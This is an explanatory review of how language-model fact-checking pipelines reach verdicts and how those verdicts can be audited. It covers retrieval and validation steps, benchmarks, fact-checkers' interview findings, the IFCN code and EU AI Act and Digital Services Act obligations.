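# Auditing language-model fact-checks: tracing a verdict to its evidence

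## How a language-model fact-checker reaches a verdict

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge factual claims against evidence. Researchers took it up because professional fact-checkers can need several days to check one claim and cannot keep up with what people publish online. The field settled early on three steps, which *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) lists as identifying a claim, retrieving evidence and generating a verdict. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can now do all three and write an explanation. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, reviewed 199 papers and found that researchers mostly regard these systems as decision support for people, not as autonomous judges of truth.

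A language-model fact-checker is a pipeline of steps that leads from a claim to a verdict. Some steps call a language model, and others run ordinary code. Most steps pass on only part of what they receive, so a reader who sees just the verdict and a few citations sees very little of the process.

### One claim, followed through

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, built such a pipeline around a small open-weights model (which anyone can download and run). They illustrate it with the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France." The checker needs three passages to settle this claim: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

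Many systems begin by splitting the claim. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models at every stage of the process using a framework called FactArena, in which the model splits the whole claim into sub-claims. This works well for compound sentences. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a claim that droplets carrying the coronavirus can travel six feet and can stay in the air for three hours, which is two claims that can be checked separately. The Acme claim is harder to split because its second half concerns a person whom only the first half identifies. The model must learn that Mira is the founder before it can search for Mira's birthplace. One of the search procedures that Pavlíček and colleagues tried therefore plans questions that depend on earlier answers.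 The model answers "Who founded Acme?" with a supporting quotation, and the program checks the quotation against the source before putting the name into the next question. Other systems leave such a claim whole. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a competition entry on numerical claims, instructs the model to return unchanged any claim that it cannot meaningfully split.

A bad split into sub-claims is hard to notice later because every following step checks those sub-claims and the user sees only the result. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) abandoned a well-known splitting prompt designed for biographies because, on general text, it often produced claims that no outside source could verify.

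The next step is search, which takes a query and a store of documents and returns a ranked list of candidate passages. Sparse search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Dense search converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. Pavlíček and colleagues also merge the two rankings. A passage scores 1/(60 + r) for each ranking it appears in, where r is its rank counted from zero, and the merged ranking orders passages by total score. Each search returns at most 40 candidates. The third Acme passage is the hardest to find because the only content word it shares with the claim is "France", and a large store will contain many passages that mention France. A second round of search can help, since a model that has been given the first two passages can search for the country Alder is in.

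Lin and colleagues retrieve far less evidence. Their pipeline sends the claim to Google once and keeps the title and snippet of the top result. The model then summarizes the key facts, and the later verdict is based on that summary rather than the page. An auditor of an Acme verdict from this pipeline would have a few lines from one website and a model's paraphrase of them. Both designs discard results below the cut-off, and unless the operator saves the full list, no later record shows that those results were candidates.

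Selection then narrows the candidates to the evidence packet, the passages that the judging model reads. Pavlíček and colleagues allow at most eight passages of up to 2,400 characters each and 16,000 characters in all, so eight full-length passages would not fit. A separate model scores each candidate against the claim, and the highest-scoring passages go in. *Stick to What You Know* uses a simpler limit for part of its work, the top five pieces of evidence from Wikipedia. Pavlíček and colleagues repeat the selection against the original claim every time new candidates arrive, so a new passage can push out an old one. If a follow-up search finally finds a passage placing Alder in France, adding it could push out the passage about Mira's birth. The remaining two passages would look relevant but would not establish the claim.

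The judge is the model call that reads the claim and the packet and returns a verdict. Most systems use some version of four labels. With all three Acme passages in the packet, the right label is *supported*. If the third passage had placed Alder in Belgium, the label would be *refuted*. If the third passage were absent, the judge should abstain, usually by returning *not enough information*. If a fourth passage gave Mira's birthplace as Lisbon, the label would be *conflicting evidence*. In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge also returns a stance and a confidence for each passage, the list of cited passages, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a written justification. The per-passage stances are probably the most useful to an auditor, but a display that shows only the label, citations and justification omits them.

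Ordinary code then validates the reply. Pavlíček and colleagues apply four rules:

- A *supported* or *refuted* verdict needs at least one passage to which the judge itself gave the matching stance, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher.
- A *supported* verdict also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- If the judge marked passages in opposite directions, the verdict has to be *conflicting evidence*, and that verdict in turn needs passages on both sides.
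- If a claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said it, what they said and when.

The program replaces any verdict that fails a rule with *not enough information*. The Acme claim could easily fail the first rule. None of its three passages supports the claim alone, so the judge might mark each one as partial support. No passage would then have the required stance, and the program would change a correct *supported* to *not enough information*. Pavlíček and colleagues saw this happen with real claims. The final label may therefore come from the program rather than the judge, and an auditor can tell which only if the system stores the verdict both before and after validation.

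The justification, the text that the system gives as its reasons, comes last in the usual diagram, but systems produce it at different points. The models of Pavlíček and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues return it together with the verdict. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), the model first writes its sub-questions, answers and checks into a structured trace, then gives the verdict. In a second competition paper, *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which is about writing whole fact-checking articles, the model receives the original fact-checker's verdict and writes the article to fit it. Such an article may be accurate and well sourced, but it cannot be an account of how the model reached the verdict, because the model was given the verdict. A milder form of the problem arises whenever validation overturns a judge, since the judge wrote its justification for the verdict that the program then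 removed.

### Three benchmarks, and what counts as enough evidence

Three public collections of labelled claims recur throughout the research.

Annotators wrote the 185,445 claims in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and altering them. Each claim is labelled *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*, and the evidence consists of sentences from the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages.

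For SciFact, Wadden and colleagues had annotators turn citation sentences, in which one scientific paper reports another's findings, into 1,409 short claims. An expert then negated some of them. The evidence consists of abstracts of scientific papers, and annotators labelled each claim-abstract pair as *supports*, *refutes* or *no information*.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collects 4,568 real claims from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations. The evidence for each claim is a set of questions with answers drawn from web pages. The dataset adds a fourth label to the usual three, *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*, which covers both claims with conflicting evidence and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context.

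All these labels depend on the idea of entailment. A passage entails a statement if the passage, supposing it is true, establishes the statement. Models trained to detect this relation are called entailment models, or NLI models, after "natural language inference". Thorne and colleagues point out that in the standard entailment task the model receives the passage, whereas a fact-checker must find it first. For evidence spread over several sentences, Wadden and colleagues use the term "rationale", meaning a minimal set of sentences that a domain expert could reasonably judge, taken together, to imply the claim. The three Acme passages form a rationale because the claim no longer follows if any one of them is removed.

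Benchmarks differ on what an annotator can reasonably infer from the evidence. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators that a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow looser inferences. If 33% of a group had received a vaccine by January 31, an annotator may reason that a claim of 50% by February 1 is unlikely to be true. The same packet can therefore warrant *refuted* under one policy and *not enough information* under another, so an auditor who disputes a verdict has to know which policy the system follows. Annotators also disagree under shared guidelines. When a second group repeated the work on 100 AVeriTeC claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

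The meaning of *Not enough information* also varies. In FEVER it means that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) uses the corresponding label when the packet does not establish the claim, regardless of what evidence exists elsewhere. If an Acme packet lacks the passage about Alder, the label clearly applies in the second sense, but we can't tell whether it applies in the first.

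A model can also reach a verdict without evidence by using parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. This knowledge doesn't help with an invented company, but real claims often concern people and events covered in the model's training data. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave the right verdict on 53.2% of the AVeriTeC development claims when it received no evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored higher, because 61% of those claims carry that label. Still, GPT-4o got about half the verdicts right without evidence, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that a model used the passages it cites. *Auditable by Construction* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about company finances, includes the same no-evidence run as a standard comparison, and adding it takes little extra work.

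### Traceability and auditability

A verdict is traceable if someone can follow it back through recorded steps to the source passages. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) places traceability on a scale. The scale starts at no record, moves through informal notes and partial excerpts to full logs with model versions and intermediate drafts, and ends at records whose origin outsiders can verify, for instance through signed metadata. The paper also warns against confusing traceability with truthfulness, because a fully logged process can still produce a poor text.

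The evidence ledger of Chen and colleagues is a compact record of this kind. For each claim it holds the packet, the judged relation between packet and claim, a confidence, a short rationale and a flag that sends doubtful claims back to the author. For Acme, it would let a reader trace the label to the three passages in a minute or so. But the ledger doesn't record the search that produced the packet. If search had never found the passage about Alder, the ledger would correctly record missing evidence but would not show that the passage was in the store. *Auditable by Construction* covers more of this gap by returning a trace of the retrieval with each answer.

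Auditability requires more than a trace. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the capacity of an AI system to be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system works. Its conditions for auditability include documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The paper is about whole systems over their whole lifetime, but the idea can be applied to a single verdict, which is auditable if someone other than the operator can establish how the system reached it and whether the evidence warrants it. If an operator keeps perfect logs but shows them to nobody, the system is traceable but outsiders can't audit it.

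Suppose such an outsider has a *supported* verdict on the Acme claim, with citations and a paragraph of justification. The outsider has five questions to ask, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

1. Does the evidence support the verdict? The cited passages, read together, have to establish that Acme's founder was born in France, with no step left for the reader to fill in.
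2. Is anything missing? A page that names a second founder, born elsewhere, would change the verdict, and the packet cannot reveal its absence.
3. Did the evidence cause the verdict? Had Acme been a famous company, the judge might have answered from parametric knowledge and cited passages that happened to agree.
4. Does the justification describe the decision? It may lay out the chain from Acme to Mira to Alder to France even though the judge took no such route.
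5. Can someone else repeat the check? That takes the same model and settings, the same packet, and sources that still exist. Schlichtkrull and colleagues stored copies of their evidence pages in the Internet Archive because web pages disappear.

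## What fact-checkers, codes and laws require

Fact-checkers already face most of these questions, because colleagues and editors usually review the evidence before a verdict is published. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents, with two to twelve years of experience, about how they reach and explain verdicts and what an automated tool would have to show them. In an interview of about an hour, each went step by step through a claim they had recently checked.

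### What ten fact-checkers want explained

The fact-checkers wanted little explanation of tools that pick out claims to check. Mistakes by these tools do little harm, since fact-checkers use several and can compare them. A Nigerian journalist had worked out that one tool seemed to flag superlatives and figures, and this rough theory was enough for the journalist to judge its suggestions.

The fact-checkers wanted more detail from tools that search for evidence: the search terms, the sources checked, why each source is relevant and how credible it is. They also look for particular kinds of sources, such as court documents, official statistics and original footage, and one Polish fact-checker's organisation avoids citing media reports that cite someone else. Automated systems mostly search news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks, so a tool could explain its search fully and still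 offer evidence that these fact-checkers would not use.

When the evidence isn't public, a fact-checker contacts an official or an academic. A search tool can't do that, so it would have to name the missing information precisely enough for a person to get it. For the Acme claim, it would have to report that no source placed Alder in a country, rather than just *not enough information*.

To explain a verdict, the interviewees wanted the specific passage, video frame or stretch of audio that led to the label, and the reasoning that connected it to the claim. An American journalist would still open every cited source to check that the tool had reported it correctly. Confidence scores were less welcome, and several interviewees did not know how developers calculate them. One asked how a score of 65 differs from a score of 74. Another would accept "70% sure" only with a reason, such as that the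 author of a key report had often had papers retracted. By that standard, the confidence scores that Pavlíček and colleagues' system gives each passage are of limited use because they come without reasons.

Seven of the ten also wanted to know where a tool came from, especially what data its developers had trained it on. Those who work in languages other than English, or in African-accented English, had found many tools unreliable.

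Interviewees' most common demand was that readers be able to repeat the check. One fact-checker described publishing every step, down to the website, the database and the page number. Some interviewees avoid paid tools because their readers could not use them. Automated justifications usually explain only why the evidence fits the label. To let readers repeat the check, they would also need to show where the system looked, what it searched for and why it kept the sources it did.

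Only three interviewees raised faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model did, and opinion across the interviews was mixed. Some would accept an explanation that was easy to pass on to readers even if the tool worked differently inside. The American journalist worried that a tool might invent its own methodology. Human fact-checks are not faithful records either. Interviewees admitted that research can be chaotic while the article makes it look orderly, and some could not fully describe how they decide, with one mentioning instinct. They expect each other's fact-checks to let a reader follow the evidence to the same conclusion. That is a weaker standard than the fourth question in the outsider's list, though a human author can at least answer an editor's questions about what was left out.

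Ten interviews can't show how common any of these views is, though Warren and colleagues report that no new themes appeared after the eighth, which suggests that the interviews covered the range of topics well. Three of the ten people worked in Poland, and all of them spoke to the researchers in English. The interviews took place in June and July 2024, and much of the discussion concerned detectors of manipulated images and the chatbots of that time. Complaints about those chatbots' wrong answers are weak evidence about current models. The needs that the fact-checkers described have probably changed less, because someone who publishes a verdict under their own name has to be able to defend it, however good the tool is.

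### Eight criteria from researchers

Four years earlier, Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, had approached the problem from the research literature. They took seven criteria from general requirements for explaining machine-learning systems and added impartiality, which they drew from writing about journalism. An explanation should be:

- **actionable**, giving the reader a next step, usually a corrected claim or a pointer to the wrong part
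- **causal**, resting on a causal model of how the inputs produce the verdict
- **coherent**, agreeing with what the user already knows, or at least with the laws of nature
- **context-full**, appearing with enough of its setting for the reader to understand it
- **interactive**, letting users give feedback to the system
- **impartial**, keeping biased evidence from influencing the explanation
- **parsimonious**, giving everything necessary with as little redundancy as possible
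- **chronological**, respecting when someone made the claim and what information existed then.

Kotonya and Toni compared ten systems with this list and gave credit if the design addressed a criterion, however well or badly. None addressed actionability, causality or chronology. Those systems are now old, but the list is still useful to compare with the interviews because it came from people who build such systems rather than people who would use them.

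The two sets of demands conflict most clearly over length. A parsimonious explanation of the Acme verdict is three sentences long. An explanation that lets someone repeat the check has to include the queries, the candidates that each search returned and the reasons for keeping a few of them. Warren and colleagues conclude that tools should not sacrifice these details for brevity. A system could provide both, with a short argument followed by the full record. One of the Polish interviewees described articles with a similar structure, which open with numbered arguments that lead to the verdict. Most readers would see only the summary, so somebody would have to check that it agrees with the record.

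Coherence suits fact-checking less well. A good fact-check often contradicts the reader's beliefs, so an explanation that had to agree with them could fail when it was most needed. Kotonya and Toni acknowledge that this criterion is subjective. In practice, they credited mainly systems that explain a verdict through explicit rules, which is a much safer interpretation.

A fact-check is harder to repeat once newer data has been published. If a politician quoted an unemployment figure in March, the fair comparison is with the figures available in March, but someone who repeats the search in December will also find later revisions. The system therefore needs a date for every source and a cut-off date for the search.

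None of the eight criteria requires a list of sources or a record of the search, but Kotonya and Toni come close to the fact-checkers' demands elsewhere in the survey. They point out that existing systems explained the final judgement but none of the steps before it. When a system can't reach a verdict, they want it to state what evidence was missing.

### The fact-checkers' own code

Many fact-checking organisations have promised to make their work repeatable by signing the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, which is based at the Poynter Institute in the United States. Independent assessors judge applicants against 31 criteria. The network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) drew on replies from 141 signatories in 71 countries, 77.5% of the total, which implies about 182 signatories.

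The International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* contains several criteria that bear directly on a verdict's evidence. A signatory has to:

- identify the source of all significant evidence, with links where possible, so that readers can replicate the work
- use the best available primary sources, and explain any use of a secondary source where no suitable primary source exists
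- check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists
- disclose interests that might affect a source's accuracy
- set out the relevant evidence that appears to support the claim as well as the evidence that appears to undermine it.

The code relaxes its rule on identifying sources when naming one would endanger someone. It also requires the organisation to publish a statement of how it selects, researches and writes its fact-checks, and to have an open corrections policy.

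These are demanding standards for the pipelines in the previous section. A verdict that rests on a summary of one search result, as in the pipeline of Lin and colleagues, would usually fail the rule on multiple sources. Even the complete Acme packet might fail it, because it has only one passage for each of the claim's three elements. On a strict reading it would need six passages, which is within the limit of eight that Pavlíček and colleagues set, but a selector that ranks passages by relevance won't necessarily choose two for each element.

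The code's criteria make no exception for fact-checks that software produces, so a signatory that published automated verdicts would have to meet them all. A company that offers a general chatbot has not committed to the code and would not normally be eligible to sign it, because the code is for organisations that regularly publish fact-checks. Assessors examine an organisation's practice as a whole, so signatory status does not certify any single verdict.

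The commitments do not mention AI. The network planned a full review for 2025 and 2026 that would consider generative AI, according to lobakmerak.netlify.app's *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*. A signatory that uses a model to judge claims should arguably disclose this in its statement of method, though no criterion explicitly requires it.

The code and the interviews agree closely on replication, but they are not independent evidence. Warren and colleagues recruited partly through the network's mailing list and at an international conference for fact-checkers, so some interviewees were probably describing rules their employers had signed.

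### What EU law covers in December 2026

The European Union has binding rules that affect automated fact-checks, mainly in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use one professionally. A fact-checking organisation that builds and uses its own tool is both a provider and a deployer.

**Logging.** The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. *Handbook on the legal and ethical obligations to developers and deployers* (Wistehube, Lavoir and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Act applies to fact-checking tools. Such a tool could count as high-risk if, for example, it identifies people from their faces or infers their emotions. An ordinary checker of written claims does neither, and Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk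 uses, does not name fact-checking. The list does include systems that help courts research facts, so the same software could become high-risk if its developer offered it to judges.

The logging duty does not yet apply, even to high-risk tools. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. As of December 2026, the AI Act therefore does not require a text fact-checker to log anything about a verdict.

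**Explanation of decisions.** Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the right covers decisions in which a human took part and applies from 2 August 2026. The July amendments kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. A published verdict on a politician's claim would rarely qualify, because the tool is not high-risk and the verdict is not a decision about the politician's legal position.

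The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Wistehube and colleagues note that where the law allows such decisions, the person can learn the logic behind them, challenge them and request human review. These rights could matter if a platform closed someone's account because of an automated verdict, but they don't help an ordinary reader of a fact-check.

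**Disclosure of AI-written text.** Article 50 comes closest to covering an ordinary automated fact-check. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. This applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The guidelines treat a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it (European Commission, 2026). An automated verdict about vaccines or an election would therefore count if it appeared on a public website. The Commission excludes a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see, so a verdict that a chatbot gives to one user would presumably be excluded too.

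Text is exempt if it has passed human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, to check its facts. Automated review doesn't count, so adding a validation step or a second model to a pipeline doesn't exempt its verdicts. The exemption also ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, so it would not cover verdicts that a system automatically revises after publication when new evidence appears.

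Established newsrooms should find the exception easy to use. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that media companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code may rely on their existing editorial procedures. For an auditor, this is slightly perverse, because readers of a carefully edited fact-check may never learn that a model proposed the verdict. Where the label does appear, it has to disclose only that AI was involved, not the evidence, the search or the reasons.

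Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on generated text. The amending regulation gave providers of systems on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks help people detect AI-written text but don't show whether a verdict is right.

**Reasons for moderation decisions.** Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services, including social media platforms, since February 2024. A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends the account behind it, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms must give the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts the platform relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. If a platform demotes a post under its misinformation policy because an automated fact-check rated it false, it must give these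 reasons to the person who posted it. Article 17 places no duty on the fact-checker who supplied the verdict, and it probably doesn't cover a label that leaves the post just as visible. It also doesn't require the platform to hand over the evidence packet or a record of the search.

Regulators can see more than users can. The amending regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the AI Act, sole responsibility for supervising providers of many systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and providers of systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The Office can order access to these systems and explanations of them, and can require operators to keep documents. These powers could well cover a fact-checking feature in a major chatbot. But the Office may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, which has no general rule that a text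 verdict must be supported by the evidence given for it.

Wistehube and colleagues write that journalists and audiences must understand why a tool flagged a fact as false, but they list this under ethics rather than law. Among other things, they suggest displaying confidence scores, though several of the interviewed fact-checkers could not interpret this kind of explanation.

The most detailed requirements for a traceable verdict therefore come from fact-checkers, in their code and the interviews. The table restates the main requirements as things an auditor could inspect or test.

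| Requirement | Where it comes from | Record or test that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can repeat the check | International Fact-Checking Network; Warren and colleagues | Search terms, links and saved sources, which a second person uses to redo the check |
| The verdict points to specific evidence | Warren and colleagues | Exact passages beside each part of the claim, which a reader compares with the original sources |
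| Key elements rest on primary sources, and on more than one source | International Fact-Checking Network | The type of each source and a count of separate sources per element |
| The fact-check shows evidence on both sides | International Fact-Checking Network | The stance of every passage in the packet, including those the judge did not cite |
| The system explains uncertainty and gaps | Warren and colleagues; Kotonya and Toni | The missing fact, the searches that failed to find it and the reason for any doubt |
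| The evidence fits the date of the claim | Kotonya and Toni | The date of the claim and of each source |
| The explanation reflects what produced the verdict | Kotonya and Toni; some interviewees | Reruns with evidence removed or changed, to see whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies |
| Readers know that AI wrote a public-interest text, unless a person reviewed it | AI Act, Article 50 | A visible label, or a record of who reviewed the substance and of any later AI edits |
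| Users learn why a platform restricted their post | Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A statement with the facts, the ground, any use of automation and the routes of appeal |

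## Why errors are hard to locate in a multi-stage pipeline

Very different runs of a pipeline can end in the same label. *Not enough information* can mean that the search missed a passage, that selection dropped it, that the judge read it and abstained, or that a validation rule replaced the judge's verdict. Each of these faults needs a different repair.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose a pipeline splits the claim, searches, selects, judges and validates, and each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five steps are right in 0.95⁵ of runs, or about 77%. In about 90% of the remaining runs, only one step is wrong, and the verdict doesn't show which one. Real steps are not independent, since a bad split leads to bad searches. If errors cluster like this, more than 77% of runs will have no errors, but a run that fails will tend to contain several and be harder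 to diagnose.

Two errors can also cancel. Imagine that the search for the Acme claim returns a passage about a different Alder, in Belgium, and that the judge misreads "Belgium" as "France". The verdict is *supported*, which is correct, so the run counts as a success when accuracy is measured. In a simple model with two labels, where every error flips the label, the five-step pipeline gives the right verdict 79.5% of the time, but all five steps are right only 77.4% of the time. About one correct verdict in 37 therefore comes from a run with a faulty step. The real share is probably much higher, because a model can also be right without using the evidence, as GPT-4o was on about half the AVeriTeC claims.

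### Errors in splitting the claim

A bad split can drop part of a text or produce unclear sub-claims. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, describe a text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. Its last sentence states that the aircraft's success will depend on its combat performance and on meeting the military's needs. One widely used splitting prompt dropped this sentence. Another kept it but produced sub-claims such as "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military", which leave out what the factor affects.

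In their pipeline, a checking model scores each sub-claim from 0 to 1 against the evidence, and the text counts as supported if the harmonic mean of the scores is above 0.5. A dropped sub-claim has no score, so if it is the false one, the rest can still pass, and the record will contain well-supported sub-claims with no sign of a problem.

Hu and colleagues ran the same pipeline with and without splitting claims into parts. On claims from Wikipedia, MiniCheck, a specialised checker, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each label) of 80.0% with whole claims and 71.1% when a prompt split each claim into about four parts. A weaker checker gained two points from the same split. On longer texts written by ChatGPT, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 65.3% to 57.9% with splitting, but rose to 67.0% after a model reviewed the split for errors and revised it. This is good evidence that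 the split caused the drop, since nothing else in the set-up had changed.

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off between better accuracy on smaller claims and the errors that splitting adds. Without splitting, accuracy is A(whole) × (1 − e), where A(whole) is the checker's accuracy on whole claims and e is the chance that retrieval misleads it. With splitting, accuracy is A(parts) × (1 − E), where E combines the errors of the split with those of several retrievals. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A strong checker that improves from 90% on whole claims to 93% on parts ends up worse, at 79% instead of 86%. A weak checker that improves from 60% to 75% ends up better, at 64% instead of 57%. These figures are illustrative, because Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error separately. The pattern fits an earlier finding in *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced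 the checker, that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 while multiplying the cost by two to four.

The evidence attached to each sub-claim also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each one. They scored verdicts with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all labels equally. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.564 on whole claims and 0.627 when it also received the sub-claims, their correct labels and the evidence for each. When a model had to predict the sub-claim labels, the score fell to 0.596. When the prompt also repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim, the score fell to about 0.43, well below the score for whole claims. Wrong sub-claim labels therefore did the most damage when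 the evidence was not clearly tied to one part of the claim.

Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a sub-claim checker that abstains spreads less error than one that guesses, but their support for this is weak. When both checkers had matched evidence, the more cautious one led to slightly worse final verdicts than the less cautious one. Its results also varied widely between runs, and it recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims.

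Splitting too little causes the opposite problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a model left a multi-part statement whole, the checker tended to accept it on evidence for only some of its parts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes keeping the split but rescoring the retrieved passages against the full claim, so that passages supporting only fragments don't count as enough.

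Bad splits can have little effect on the scores. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions, researchers read 120 randomly chosen text segments with their splits and found problems in 11. Most of the problems were minor, and none was an omission. Correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.07 for the affected segments and 0.006 over the whole sample. An auditor can repeat this test with little effort by correcting a split by hand, rerunning the rest of the pipeline and checking whether the verdict changes.

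### Following the evidence to the verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues extended this kind of test to the whole pipeline. They took 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which includes claims written to defeat fact-checking systems. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 made all the judgements in the main comparison. For each claim, the researchers checked whether the evidence the benchmark's annotators had relied on was in the store, among the search candidates and in the packet. They also saved the verdict before and after validation.

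The system checked every claim under two conditions. In the first, it searched tiny stores that held only evidence selected by annotators: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and, for each AVeriTeC claim, the annotators' questions and answers. Almost any search succeeds in such a store, so the remaining errors must mostly come from later steps. In the second, it searched about 21 million Wikipedia passages or the full archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

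With the small stores, one search delivered the complete annotated evidence to the judge for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system's final verdict was still wrong for 62 of those 228 claims. Selection had dropped evidence in two of these cases, and four were technical failures such as a malformed reply. The judge had the complete evidence in the other 56.

Most of these errors were abstentions. The system returned *not enough information* for 34 claims that the benchmarks label *supported* or *refuted*, and for 33 of them the packet contained the complete evidence. The judge itself abstained on 15 of the 33 and reached a verdict on the other 18, but a validation rule overturned each verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe all 18 verdicts as decisive, but their claim-by-claim list includes two of *conflicting evidence*. Eight of the 18, including those two, did not match the benchmark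 label, so switching off the rules would have corrected the other ten.

The judge's 15 abstentions are less clearly mistakes. In one, the judge declined to rule out that a film described as science fiction was also a horror film. A film can be both, and the judge's caution resembles FEVER's own guidance that a Colombian singer might also be Canadian. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated source, and the judge objected that this did not settle whether the event had happened. In others, it declined to take a simple step, such as dividing two stated counts to check a percentage. Claude proposed these finer categories and no independent reader validated them, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

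With the small stores, adaptive search procedures used about two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. The procedure that plans questions around earlier answers, which seems ideal for the Acme claim, scored 14 to 23 points lower than a single search. Every plan, answer and quotation had to be a valid structured reply, so the procedure had many more places to fail. The five-step arithmetic applies here with more steps, but part of the loss came from scoring, which counted a task as failed if any step broke, even when the judge still returned a verdict.

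### The Labor Day claim

In one FEVER case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the annotated sentence, which states that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered *supported* in the verdict field. No passage had been marked as supporting the claim, so the program applied its rule on matching stances and changed the verdict to *not enough information*.

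The final answer was wrong, although the search, the selection and the judge's reading of the passage were all correct. The rule prevented a false *supported* label, but it could only make the system abstain. This run would score as a success on retrieval and a failure on accuracy. A user who saw only the label would probably assume the system had found nothing useful.

The same contradiction appeared in five of the 33 cases. In all five, a program that derived the verdict from the passage stances would have returned the benchmark's label. A second experiment suggests that the reliability of this repair depends on the model family, so testing it on one family is not enough. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical packets to ten judges from eight model families and found 27 such contradictions, spread over eight of the judges. The stances pointed to the benchmark's label in all 14 cases from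 the three Qwen models, but in only five of the 13 from other families.

### What the validation rules cost

The four rules from the first section changed 24 verdicts with the small stores. Each change removed a correct verdict, turned a wrong verdict into a correct abstention, or replaced one wrong answer with another.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Correct verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong either way |
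|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage must have the matching stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| The evidence must cover the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed passages and a *conflicting evidence* verdict must go together | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Cited passages must establish who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules barely changed accuracy on the two Wikipedia datasets but lowered it from 71% to 65% on AVeriTeC. A program that always answered *refuted* would have scored 66% on these claims, though it would have gotten every claim with one of the other three labels wrong.

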